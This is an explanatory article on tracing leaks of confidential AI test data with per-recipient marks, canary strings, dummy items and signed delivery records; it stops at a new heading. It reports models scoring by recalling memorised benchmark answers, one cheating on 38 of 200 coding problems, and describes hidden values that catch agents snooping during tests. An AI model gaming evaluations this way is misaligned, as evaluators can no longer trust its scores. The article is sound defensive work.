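# Per-recipient identifiers for tracing leaks and misuse of confidential AI evaluation data

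## Email aliases, canary strings and confidential test data

A per-recipient identifier is a mark that is different in each recipient's copy of a document. If text from the document turns up where it should not be, the owner reads the mark and looks up who had that copy. Database researchers call such a mark a fingerprint. *NCorr-FP* (2025), which proposes a fingerprinting scheme for tables of records, requires a good fingerprint to identify the right recipient, leave the data useful, and survive changes to the copy, whether innocent or malicious. Ideally, the owner can also read it without the original data.

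AI developers have reason to want such marks on their *evaluation data*, meaning the questions, answer keys, tasks and grading instructions they use to test a model. Some of this material is confidential, but outside contractors and testers need copies of it. If a developer sends the same file to ten organisations and later finds it on a public website, any of the ten could be the source. Sending each organisation a slightly different version may let the developer trace the leak to one of them.

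Many people already do something like this with email.

### One address for each contact

A person who wants to know which companies give away email addresses can give each company a different one. KrebsOnSecurity's *The Security Pros and Cons of Using Email Aliases* (2022) describes the routine, which comes to this:

1. On signing up with a shop, the user creates an address for that shop alone. This is an alias: mail sent to it ends up in the user's ordinary inbox.
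2. The user notes which shop has which alias and never uses the alias anywhere else.
3. The shop writes to the alias, as it should.
4. One day a stranger writes to it. Only the shop had the address, so the shop either passed it on or lost it to a thief.

Readers have often alerted KrebsOnSecurity to a breach on this evidence alone, and they were usually right, even when the company did not yet know about it. This is a journalist's experience rather than a count, but it is consistent with the cases below.

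*Consistent, Yet Anonymous, Web Access with LPWA* (Gabber, Gibbons, Kristol and colleagues, 1999) describes an early automatic version from Bell Laboratories, a service that created a new email address for each website where a user registered. Each address was a string of letters and digits that encrypted the user's real address, and the service held the decryption key. If a shop sold its customer list to spammers, they could forge the sender's name and vary the message, but their mail would reach the user only if they kept the shop's alias unchanged. The user could block all mail to that alias without losing mail from other sites. A small table of aliases and websites on the user's own machine showed which site was responsible, even when a third party sent the mail. That table is a simple *issuing record*, a record of which mark went to which recipient. Apple's *How to use Hide My Email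 with iCloud+* describes a present-day equivalent that gives subscribers random addresses that forward to their inbox.

The inference in step 4 depends on nobody having guessed the address and on the address not having leaked from the user's own side. The complaint in *Elvey v. TD Ameritrade, Inc* (2007), a class action against an American stockbroker, describes one customer's efforts to check both. Matthew Elvey alleged that he gave the broker a unique address in October 2006 and began to get spam there in mid-November, all of it promoting cheap stocks. In February 2007 he gave the broker another address, after setting up a separate hard drive with its own operating system. He used that drive only to log in to Ameritrade and read its mail, so that nothing on his everyday system could leak the address. The new address still got spam, and the two addresses received more than 80 spam messages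 in total. Elvey ruled out guessing because his other addresses at the same domain showed no sign of it. Another customer of the broker, at a different domain, also got stock spam, including at addresses that contained random strings of numbers.

Elvey alleged that only he and Ameritrade had the addresses, but by his own account a third company ran the server that handled his mail. That company is an unlikely source because the other customer also received spam. Investment Executive's *TD Ameritrade finds unauthorized code in its systems* reported that an internal investigation had found code giving access to a customer database, from which someone had retrieved names and email addresses. So the aliases correctly identified Ameritrade as the source, but they could not have shown how the data got out, and the complaint left open whether the disclosure was deliberate.

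Dropbox, the file storage company, had a similar experience in 2012, when users began to complain of spam at addresses they had given to nobody else. According to Dropbox's *Security update new features*, someone had used a stolen password to open an employee's account and found a document containing users' addresses. Here too the aliases identified the company that held the data, but not the person who took it.

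### When the label comes off

Plus-addressing creates an alias by adding a plus sign and a label to an existing address, as in name+shop@example.com. *Sieve Email Filtering* (Murchison, 2008), an internet standard for sorting such mail, divides the part before the @ sign into a "user" and a "detail". Mail for ken+sieve@example.org, for example, goes to a mailbox called "sieve" in Ken's account. Ken can invent labels on the spot and needs no forwarding service, but anyone who steals the address can delete the label and use Ken's real address.

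Alex Holden, founder of the security firm Hold Security, told KrebsOnSecurity that certain groups of data thieves have standing rules for deleting the labels from email aliases. His firm had just obtained a cache of a billion stolen credentials, and thieves had already removed the labels from most of it. Only about 0.03 per cent of the breached records in circulation include an alias, although that figure also reflects how few people use them.

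A readable label also lets the holder of the data see who could detect a leak. After a breach in 2021, the Dutch web shop Allekabels announced that a former employee had stolen data on 5,000 customers, and notified them. The news outlet RTL Nieuws then obtained a copy of the database from a hacker who was selling the records of 3.6 million customers. It found that the number of customers who had signed up with an alias was also 5,000. RTL argued that the shop had warned only the people most likely to find out about the leak anyway.

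The main difficulty in tracing test data is that an added identifier can be removed without making the data less useful. For example, a random string at the top of a file of test questions can be deleted without changing the questions or their answers, and the file is just as useful for training a model. Email aliases that add a label after a plus sign have the same weakness, because the address works without the label. An opaque alias survives copying because a thief needs it for mail to arrive.

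An opaque email alias is hard to alter because changing one character usually leaves an address that reaches nobody. To come closer to this with test data, a developer has to put the mark in the questions and answers, which are the part a thief wants. That mark is still easier to remove, because a question is usually still good after one word is changed.

Email aliases have two other advantages over test data. The owner of an alias learns of a leak without looking for it, because the spam arrives in the inbox. Leaked test questions can go unnoticed in a private forum or a training set for years unless the developer searches for them. The owner can also switch off a leaked alias, but the developer cannot withdraw a question that others have already read.

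### Canary traps and canary strings

Putting the identifying mark in the text that a leaker wants is an old espionage technique. In a *canary trap*, the owner of a secret gives each suspect a different version of it and sees which version leaks. The name comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, whose hero, Jack Ryan, has written a classified report in 96 numbered copies. Each summary paragraph has six versions, and each copy contains a different combination of them. Ryan made the paragraphs lurid so that a reporter would want to quote them word for word.

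Ryan mentions over a thousand possible combinations, which would fit four paragraphs with six versions each (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296). If he spread the versions evenly, one quoted paragraph would narrow the 96 copies to about 16, and two would narrow them to two or three. Three paragraphs have 216 combinations, enough to give each copy a unique one. The method relies on the reporter to quote the text, as an email alias relies on the mail system to carry the address, but it is less dependable because a reporter can paraphrase.

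Clancy coined the name for an existing method. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, described it in *Spycatcher*, also published in 1987, as a standard practice called the barium meal test. The method is easy to defeat. After a series of leaks at the carmaker Tesla in 2008, Elon Musk reportedly sent each employee a slightly different email. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own version, which gave employees a copy they could leak without identifying themselves.

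A case from Canada went better. Elections Alberta, the province's election office, gives political parties the List of Electors, which covers 2.9 million people. Its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) states that each copy has security features that identify the recipient. In April 2026 the office announced that an outside group, the Centurion Project, was using the Republican Party of Alberta's copy, and it obtained an injunction. A day later, its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) referred to "seeded names" in that copy. An invented entry that appears in only one recipient's copy is a *dummy item*. A developer can plant one in a test as an extra question.

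The office also began to check petitions for the seeded names, since a planted name on a signature sheet would be a reason to examine that sheet more closely. The seeded names could not be used to identify everyone who had received the list, so the office needed a court order, which gave the party and the group four days to identify everyone to whom they had given the list or access to it.

A *canary string* is a distinctive random string that the owner puts in a document to detect whether the document turns up elsewhere. Unlike a per-recipient identifier, it is normally the same in every copy, as in the public AI benchmark BIG-bench. An owner who finds the string elsewhere knows that a copy got there, but not whose copy it was. A per-recipient identifier can be as simple as a different random string in each file or as elaborate as Ryan's paragraphs. Email aliases are also per-recipient identifiers,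 and researchers have used them to monitor what Facebook apps do with users' data.

### Who holds confidential test data

Developers use outside firms for some of their testing. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported on Irregular, a testing firm that had worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One outside firm can therefore receive test data from several competitors at once. A developer that traces a leak to such a firm still has to consider the firm's many employees and systems.

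Data contractors can also be breached. Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). The concern was about training data and methods, but a contractor that wrote confidential test questions would be open to the same kind of attack.

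Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, described two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but called both near-misses.

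Exposure matters because a test question is informative only while the model has not seen it. A developer learns something about a model's ability in chemistry by giving it 300 new problems. If the problems and their answers were in the training data, which is known as *contamination*, the model can score well by recalling the answers, and the developer cannot tell from the score alone whether it did. The developer then has to pay experts to write new problems, and can no longer compare new models fairly with old ones on the same test. Even a small leak can cast doubt on the whole test if the developer cannot tell which questions leaked.

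### Leak, misuse and what happens to the text

A recipient *leaks* evaluation data by passing it to someone who has no right to it. *Misuse* is forbidden use by the recipient itself, such as training a model on the questions or giving them to an AI service. A contractor who pastes an answer key into a chatbot to check it for mistakes may not intend to publish anything, but the company that runs the chatbot now has the text too. If a thief breaks in and steals the data, the recipient has neither leaked nor misused it.

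The evidence available to a developer depends on where its confidential test data ends up. If someone posts the data on a website, the developer can compare the text with its record of who received which identifier. If someone trains a model on the data, the model's owner may only let outsiders query it. If someone enters the data into a chatbot, the only evidence may be in the provider's logs.

The condition of the text matters as much as the route it took. Suppose a developer sends out a file of 300 questions with a random string in the header, small differences of wording from copy to copy, and one dummy item in each. Someone who has a copy can do any of the following:

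- **Copy it verbatim.** Every mark goes along, and the developer has only to look it up.
- **Delete the mark.** The header string goes in a second. The dummy item is harder to find, but a suspicious recipient can throw out a few odd-looking questions and lose very little.
- **Publish an excerpt.** Three questions have only the marks that happen to be in those three, and the dummy item is probably not among them.
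- **Reword it.** A language model can rephrase the whole file, which may wipe out the differences of wording. A dummy item has a better chance, because its subject matter is still unique to one copy.
- **Combine copies.** Two recipients who compare their files can see every place where they differ, and so where to look for the marks. This is *collusion*.
- **Train a model on it.** There may then be no text left to inspect at all, unless the model reproduces some of it.

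A recipient can do more than one of these, and some don't require bad intent. A contractor who converts the file to another format may lose the header without noticing, and one who puts three questions on a slide has made an excerpt.

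## What a shared canary string can show

A canary string in a test has two uses. Before training, a developer can search its data for the string and remove every document that contains it. After training, anyone can ask the model for the string. If a model with no web access recites it, the training data almost certainly included text that contained it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) defines canary strings by this second use, as a way to check whether a particular document was in a model's training data.

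Using the string to filter training data conflicts with using it to detect whether a model was trained on the document, because if every developer filtered perfectly, no model could recite the string. A recitation therefore shows that filtering failed or never happened. The absence of a recitation shows much less. The developer may have removed the whole document, but someone may also have deleted the string and kept the questions, or the string may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it. Statistical tests can sometimes detect a planted string that a model never recites.

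### BIG-bench and the models that recite its string

The best-known canary string belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models from 2022. Every task contains the same long hexadecimal string. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, discussions of the benchmark were supposed to include it too. Later benchmarks made their own strings, many of which contain the BIG-bench string, so a developer who filters on the original also catches them. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, four tests used in public rankings of models, have no canary string, so anyone who suspects contamination has to argue for it indirectly.

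The string has got into several models. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relayed a report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained as an assistant, both reproduce it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus and two leading models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Gemini's case is easy to explain because Google chooses not to filter on canary strings. Claude's is harder to explain. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model and its testing, Anthropic reported that it had dropped documents containing the BIG-bench string or the Alignment Research Center's similar string. It also acknowledged that some test documents get past its filters because of unusual formatting. That could explain how the string got into the training data, but Anthropic's public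 statements don't establish whether it does.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still uses the string filter. The earlier card described it in a section on decontamination, but the table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no such section. The newer card names deduplication and classification among the company's methods of cleaning training data.

### Filtering on the string or on the questions

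Google searches its training data for the text of benchmark questions instead of looking for canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this method is weaker because it misses any benchmark that Google didn't think to include. The post also raises a concern about pages that discuss a test without being part of it, such as a blog post in which a model works through the problems, or a conversation among ornithologists about the answer to a question on hummingbirds.

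A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is the stronger of the two because it is designed to catch the hummingbird question and the blog post whether or not they contain a canary string. The commenter would still prefer to use both methods.

The hummingbird example favours Google's method of searching for the questions themselves. Ornithologists discussing a bird are unlikely to include a canary string, so a string filter would miss their discussion. But Google's method works only if Google has the questions. Another company with a confidential test would have to hand its questions over, which it wants to avoid. With a public string, the company can ask for the test to be removed from training data without showing anyone the contents.

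Anthropic's account of Opus 4.5 describes test material that got past both methods together. The company filtered on strings and removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer tests, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped documents with more than 40 per cent overlap. Reworded questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, still remained in the training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models.

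Anthropic noticed the effect in one of the model's answers. Asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model worked its way to 27,903 and 32,768, which add up to 60,671, but then wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation and suggested attaching canary strings to models' answers as well as to the tests.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists canary strings and searches for overlapping text among the checks that need the fewest resources. Each method catches documents that the other misses, so developers have good reason to use both.

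### What follows from a recitation

If a model recites the BIG-bench string, its training data included text containing the string, but that text may not have included any BIG-bench questions. The string also appears in blog posts about AI testing and inside the longer strings of other benchmarks. A developer could remove every BIG-bench task and still train a model on dozens of pages that quote the string.

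Reproducing a test's content is better evidence of contamination than reproducing its canary string. The report that jmason.ie passed on also covered 19 BIG-bench tasks, and GPT-4-base recalled large portions of the code for four of them. A page that only mentions the string wouldn't have contained that code, though some of the code could have come from a copy outside BIG-bench.

### AgentFairBench's published string

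The owner of a private test might hope to do better, since fewer people have it. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tried to use a canary string to detect such leaks. Their benchmark measures whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. It has a public set of profiles for practice and a private set for verified scores.

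The 28-character string consists of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six characters that look random. Morla and colleagues published it in the project's online repository and attached it to every private item. They left it off the public profiles, which they use as clean text for measuring false alarms.

Their detector scans the output that people submit to the leaderboard in two stages:

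1. It looks for an exact match, ignoring capitals and treating any run of spaces as one.
2. It then slides a 28-character window along the text and computes a similarity of 1 − *d*/28 at each position. Here *d* is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the window into the string. A similarity of 0.85 or more counts as a match.

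The second stage is for models that have memorized the string imperfectly. It tolerates four errors (a similarity of 0.857) but not five (0.821).

Morla and colleagues ran the detector on 528 pieces of text from models whose prompts had never contained the string. It flagged none of them, and the highest similarity was 0.308. If the pieces were independent, this result would still be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

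They also calculated the probability that the string would appear at a given position in random text as 16⁻²⁸, or about 2 in 10³⁴. That figure assumes that all 28 characters are random, but 22 of them are ordinary words and hyphens. A model that has learned the benchmark's name and the usual format of canary strings could produce those 22 without having seen the string. If it then generated six hexadecimal digits at random, all six would be correct about once in 17 million attempts. But the second stage allows four errors, so only two of the six digits need to match, and the chance of at least two matching is about 5 per cent.

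This matters little in the detector's ordinary use, because nothing about assessing a loan application would lead a model to write the benchmark's name. It would matter if someone asked a model to recall the string and treated a nearly correct answer as proof. Making the random part of the string longer would fix the problem.

### Why a secret string is stronger

Even an exact recitation of the string can't show that the private set leaked, because public pages alone would be enough to explain it. The repository is public and the paper prints the string in full, so a developer who had never heard of AgentFairBench could collect either one in an ordinary web crawl. Morla and colleagues argue that a recitation does show a leak if the model's developers never had access to the repository, but in practice nobody could establish that they had no such access.

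Morla and colleagues call the canary string a tripwire rather than a test of contamination, because a submitter could have pasted the repository into a prompt, and because a paraphrase of the private items wouldn't contain the string.

A string that appears only in the private items would be much better evidence. A model that recited it could not have learned it from public pages, so the string must have come from the private set or the owner's records. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) applies the same reasoning to cheating during a test. It proposes hiding random values in parts of the test environment that an honest AI agent has no reason to look at. If one of those values appears in the agent's output, the agent has looked where it shouldn't have, and its score is unreliable.

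The owner would also need to show that the secret string existed before the leak, or a sceptic could suspect the owner of inventing it afterwards. One way is to publish a hash of the string in advance, which is a short code computed from the text. Once the owner reveals the string, anyone can check it against the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to a long random string. A six-character secret would be too short, since a computer could try all 17 million possibilities in seconds. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, already publishes a hash that commits its makers to the contents of 1,200 private items.

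Developers can't filter on a secret string they don't know, so the private items would also need a public string. If the items leaked, a developer who filtered on the public string would discard them along with the secret string. This would keep the items out of that developer's training data, but the owner might never learn of the leak.

*MedPhysBench* can recover from a leak more easily because it generates its private items from a secret key, and a new key produces a new set. This method suits calculations whose numbers can change, but it wouldn't replace questions that experts wrote one by one. It also doesn't show the owner where the leak came from.

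### Contamination without a culprit

Even very strong evidence of contamination may not identify who caused it. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in code, using 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty grading and contamination.

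OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One, a Django problem, required a setting called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests checked for but the problem description never clearly specified. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about every problem. GPT-5 had the official fix in front of it and up to 15 turns in which to vary its approach. Since it could have given the answer away, a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints. All three models turned out to know some of the material:

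- GPT-5.2 reproduced an official fix from a short piece of the problem description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix when it had only the problem's identification number.

The Gemini result is the hardest to explain away, because the number contains nothing about the fix.

These recitations show that the models saw the material in training, but not that anyone leaked it. The problems and fixes come from public repositories that many developers use as training data, and the release notes are public too. A developer could have trained on Django's code without using SWE-bench. OpenAI recommends password protection and strict filtering on canary strings, but filtering on a string in the benchmark's files would not have excluded the original code found elsewhere on the web. Newer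 models have the same problem. The software security company Endor Labs found that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 problems in the company's own coding test, almost always by recalling published fixes from its training data.

Confidential test data is different because someone must have let it out, but a shared string can't identify who. If several contractors hold the same file, a model is equally likely to recite its secret string whichever of them leaked it, and just as likely to if a thief took the file from the developer's own computers. A developer who already thought one contractor was twice as likely to leak as another should still think so after the model recites the string.

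## Preparing and recording a separate copy for each recipient

Before marking a copy of the test, a developer should ask whether the recipient needs one. A contractor who writes or checks questions has to read them, but a partner who only wants to know its model's score doesn't need a copy, because the developer can run the test and send back the result.

### Running the test instead of sending it

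ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on puzzles and games, runs its unpublished tasks itself. Its donors, which include AI labs, get no privileged access to the tasks. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, has a similar rule for its private set. Outsiders supply a connection to their model, and the benchmark's makers run the test.

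This still shows the questions to whoever operates the model. ARC Prize requires these operators to agree to retain none of the data, but it calls the set it uses with them "semi-private" because it expects some leakage over time. It also replaces the benchmark with a new version about once a year. Such agreements can fail without either side knowing. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the security firm Dragos put fake secrets in about two million prompts, and attackers used some of the secrets even though Dragos had flagged the prompts for zero retention.

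*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot meant to hide the questions from the model's owner too. The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished safety prompts inside a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running, so both sides can check the program before they send anything. The evaluator then uploads the prompts, Google uploads the model, and the enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code.

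Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but the technical report supports a weaker claim. The evaluator could not inspect all of Gemini's code because some of it stayed secret, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The method also assumes that the cloud company won't collude with the chip's manufacturer, and in the pilot the cloud company was Google, which owned the model being tested. The evaluator accepted this, and the method is still much better than sending the prompts in plain text. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to computing time, but the legal agreements and code review take a lot of work.

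A recipient who does need questions may not need all of them. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by the research group Epoch AI, says that OpenAI has these problems and their solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back. If an OpenAI model did far better on the shared problems than on the other 50, Epoch AI would have reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the shared ones. The comparison is rough, though, because chance alone can easily move a score on 50 problems by 7 percentage points. NIST, the US standards agency, also notes that evaluators can share a representative subset of their tasks and hold back a test set.

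Dividing the questions also lets the developer identify a copy without marking it. If only one contractor ever had question 212, for example, that question is enough to tell which copy it came from.

Finally, a recipient who needed the last version may not need the next one. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026), a proposed system for selling streams of data, treats an unused copy as pure risk because it can leak without benefiting anyone. The system stops deliveries to customers who don't report using the previous one. A customer can file a false report, but a developer with twelve recipients can ask them directly.

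### Organisation, team or person

The developer next has to decide who counts as one recipient. If a firm with 40 employees gets a single mark, the developer can trace a leak only to the firm, which then has to search its own records. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes controls that would help with such a search. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers, and METR collects logs from most of its platforms and checks them for unauthorised access. If a developer traced a leak to METR's copy, METR could start its search with those researchers and logs.

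Forty personal copies should be more informative, but only if each person uses their own. If one employee puts a copy on the shared drive and the others work from it, the mark on a leaked copy identifies the uploader, whoever leaked it. The developer should therefore assign marks to the smallest unit that actually keeps its own copy. It can also mark at two levels, with a random string for each person and a dummy item for each firm, because strings take no effort to produce but someone has to write the dummy items.

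Each delivery should have a new identifier, even when the recipient is the same. The developer can then tell whether a leak came from, for example, the March or the June delivery. Faisal (2026) reports in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that HD Moore, who led the Dragos study, went further and used each fake secret only once, in a single prompt to a single provider.

### Generating the identifiers

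The simplest identifier is a random 128-bit number, written as 32 hexadecimal digits. With *n* deliveries, the probability that any two get the same number is about *n*(*n* − 1)/2¹²⁹, which is 2 in 10³⁷ for twelve deliveries and about 1.5 in 10²⁷ for a million. Six hexadecimal digits would be too few, because the probability would rise to about 4 in a million for twelve deliveries and about 3 per cent for a thousand.

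The developer can also compute identifiers with a keyed hash, which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a number that looks random. For example, the developer could hash the text "Contractor A, version 3, 1 December 2026, copy 1" with the key and use the first 128 bits of the result as the identifier. The collision probability is the same. Anyone with the key can compute the identifier again, so the developer can recover it even after losing the register.

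The hash needs a secret key because, with an ordinary hash, a contractor who guessed the format of the text being hashed could compute a competitor's identifier and plant it in a leaked file. A readable label such as "contractor-A-v3" is even easier to forge, since changing one letter would put the blame on someone else.

For twelve copies, random numbers and a backup of the register are enough. A keyed hash is more convenient if every question has its own tag, because twelve copies of a 300-question test would need 3,600 tags.

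### Where to put them

*BetterBench* (2024), a set of recommendations for people who make AI tests, advises putting a canary string in the main code and in every public file of prompts or data. A per-recipient identifier can go in the same places, but it is more easily lost from some than from others.

| Place | What removes it | When it still works |
|---|---|---|
| File header | Deleting one line, or copying only the questions | Someone passes on the whole file |
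| Metadata, such as document properties | Saving in another format, or pasting the text elsewhere | Someone forwards the original file |
| Tag on every question | One search-and-replace, if the tags look alike | Someone copies a few complete records |
| Dummy item | Noticing it, or publishing an excerpt without it | Someone strips the tags or changes the format |
| Contact address or web link unique to the copy | Deleting or replacing it | Someone writes to the address or opens the link |

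Each tag should be different, even within one copy. If the same 32 digits follow all 300 questions, anyone who notices them can delete them all with one find-and-replace, without knowing the format. Different tags of the same length aren't much harder to remove, but a careless person may miss a few.

An address or link can alert the owner to a leak, as an email alias does. It can also give false alarms, because mail filters and chat programs often open links automatically to check them or show a preview. A visit from the recipient's own network on the day of delivery is very weak evidence of a leak.

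Encrypting each copy with a different password protects the file on its way to the recipient but leaves no mark in the decrypted text.

Putting an identifier in each of these places takes little effort, so a developer can use all of them. Identifiers in the header and metadata will catch people who aren't trying to hide anything, and a recipient who deletes them may believe the copy can no longer be traced.

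### Keeping marks out of the prompt and the score

A file of test questions usually has separate fields for the question, the answer and other information. The identifier should go in a field that the test software doesn't send to the model. If it were in the prompt, the model might detect from the random digits that it is being tested, and each recipient would be testing it with slightly different prompts.

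Even marks that people can't see may affect scores. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) describes a benchmark with hidden watermarks in its private data and compares seven models on marked and unmarked images. The confidence intervals for the change in score stayed below 1.5 per cent for five of the models but reached 3.9 per cent for one.

An identifier in the prompt would also go to the company that runs the model. If the company later trained on its logs, the new model might recite the identifier even though the recipient had only run the test as agreed. However, if the identifier is left out of the prompt, someone who steals those logs gets the questions without it.

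Dummy items go to the model too, because the recipient could identify them if the software skipped them. If a question contains a unique web link, an AI agent might therefore open it in the middle of the test, so the link is better placed in the instructions for human graders.

A good dummy item looks like the items around it. Unlike the invented names in Alberta's voter lists, it needs a correct answer and the usual difficulty. Its subject matter should appear in no other copy. The developer should search the web for the item before sending it out, to avoid later mistaking an older page for a leak.

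The score should exclude dummy items. Suppose a model answers 180 of 300 real questions correctly, which is 60 per cent, and each copy also has two dummies. If the dummies counted, a recipient would report 60.3 per cent (182 of 302) if the model got both dummies right, and 59.6 per cent (180 of 302) if it got both wrong. The recipient should therefore send back the result for each question and let the developer calculate the score, because a list of questions to ignore would reveal the dummies.

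If each copy contains two dummies and someone publishes a random tenth of the file, the chance that the published part includes a dummy is only about 19 per cent. To raise this to 90 per cent, the developer would need 22 dummies in every copy and would have to pay to write them and run them each time.

### The issuing record

A mark is of little use as evidence if the only proof of who had it is a spreadsheet that the developer could have edited yesterday. Oda's system has both sides sign for each delivery. Applied to a test, the procedure would be:

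1. The developer records a hash of the unmarked test and the date.
2. It makes the recipient's copy and sends it.
3. The recipient computes a hash of the file it received and signs a statement with that hash, the names of both parties, a reference to the unmarked test, and a number that the developer never uses again. The number prevents anyone from presenting an old signature as a receipt for a new delivery.
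4. The developer checks the signature, adds its own and stores the dated record along with the exact file.

Suppose a dummy question about a chlorine leak in Antwerp turns up on a forum, and the developer says that only Contractor B had it. Contractor B replies that the developer wrote the question last week and added it to the copy the developer kept. The developer can produce that copy and compute its hash. If the hash matches the one that Contractor B signed in December, the question was already in the file then, because changing even one character would have changed the hash. Having signed the hash, Contractor B also can't credibly deny receiving the file.

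The provider can still frame a customer, contrary to Oda's conclusion, because it made the marked copy and still has it. A dishonest employee of the developer could post Contractor B's version on the forum, and so could a thief who broke into the developer's archive. The signature shows what was in the copy and that Contractor B had it, but not that Contractor B was the only one who had it.

The signature also does not establish which features of the file are marks. A developer that looked for marks only after the leak could compare many small details until one seemed to point to Contractor B. To rule this out, the developer can list all the marks before delivery and deposit a hash of the list with a lawyer or auditor.

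Oda's prototype keeps its records on a blockchain. Recording one delivery on the main Ethereum network would cost about $4 at the prices Oda assumes. Oda also allows for signed receipts in an audited database, which would be enough for a developer with a few contractors.

The people who prepare the copies should not be the only ones with access to the record. Someone else should hold the key for the identifiers, because anyone who has both the key and the unmarked test can make a copy that appears to come from any recipient. The record should also list everyone at the developer who handled the marked files, since they too will be suspects if a copy leaks.

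When the developer runs the test itself, it should keep a similar record of each run. *GUIGuard-Bench* recommends noting the version of the test, the model's name and version, the connection used, the time of submission and the number of retries. The record shows which companies' systems the questions have passed through.

### One address for each of 1,024 apps

No AI laboratory or evaluator appears to have published a procedure for giving each recipient a differently marked copy of a test. METR's account covers six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models, but neither it nor ARC Prize's testing policy mentions marked copies. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a similar method, in which tests are reworded using a secret key, but it uses one key per benchmark rather than one per recipient. Some laboratories may mark their copies without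 disclosing it, because a public description would help people remove the marks.

Farooqi, Musa and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *CanaryTrap*, a study of what happens to the email addresses people share when they log in to other websites with Facebook. They chose 1,024 apps at random from websites that offered Facebook login and asked for an email address.

In their main method, the researchers gave each app its own email address. They set up a mail server and made addresses from common first names and surnames. A program attached the first address to a Facebook account, installed the first app, waited 15 minutes for it to collect the address, and uninstalled the app. The program then changed the address and moved on to the next app. The researchers installed the apps in December 2018 and then monitored the inboxes for more than a year.

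The researchers received 12,704 emails at the addresses assigned to 332 apps. Software compared each sender with the app's name and website and flagged 422 emails as coming from somebody else. The researchers read these and found that 69 had come from the apps themselves, under a different domain name. The remaining 353 had gone to the addresses assigned to 16 apps.

Those 16 apps hadn't all misused the address:

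- Three apps' addresses received malicious mail, including Viagra advertisements and a ransom scam, from senders with no known connection to the app.
- Four received unrelated mail, such as promotional offers, from unknown senders. One of these apps had mentioned sharing data with partners in its privacy policy.
- Five received unrelated mail from companies whose connection to the app was public.
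- Four received mail that helped to provide the app's own service. Facebook allowed this, and Farooqi and colleagues don't count it as misuse.

The addresses reliably identified the apps, but the researchers had to check the mail's content and sender to decide whether anything was wrong. Two of the three apps with malicious mail belonged to websites that may have suffered breaches. Like the TD Ameritrade customers, the researchers could tell from an address where the data had been, but not how it got out.

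Addresses made of ordinary names are easier to guess than random strings. To check for guessing, Farooqi and colleagues collected all mail sent to addresses that didn't exist on their server. None of it was spam, so spammers are unlikely to have guessed the addresses that did exist.

An app's absence from the results doesn't rule out misuse, because some apps may never have received the address. In a sample of 100, the program failed to install 7 per cent, another 6 per cent led to a website error, and 31 per cent required more information to complete the registration.

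Facebook also listed the advertisers that had uploaded an address belonging to the account. Nine of them had no recognisable link to any of the apps. But a unique mark can identify the source of a leak only if it is visible where the data turns up. Facebook showed the advertisers' names but not which address each had used, so Farooqi and colleagues couldn't tell which app was responsible.

The researchers also asked a sample of apps to delete their data and reached 87 of them. Only 29 confirmed that they had done so, and 13 of those later sent email to the address. Contracts for test data often require a recipient to delete its copy, and a developer should keep its register even after recipients report that they have done this.

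### Covering 1,024 recipients with 64 marks

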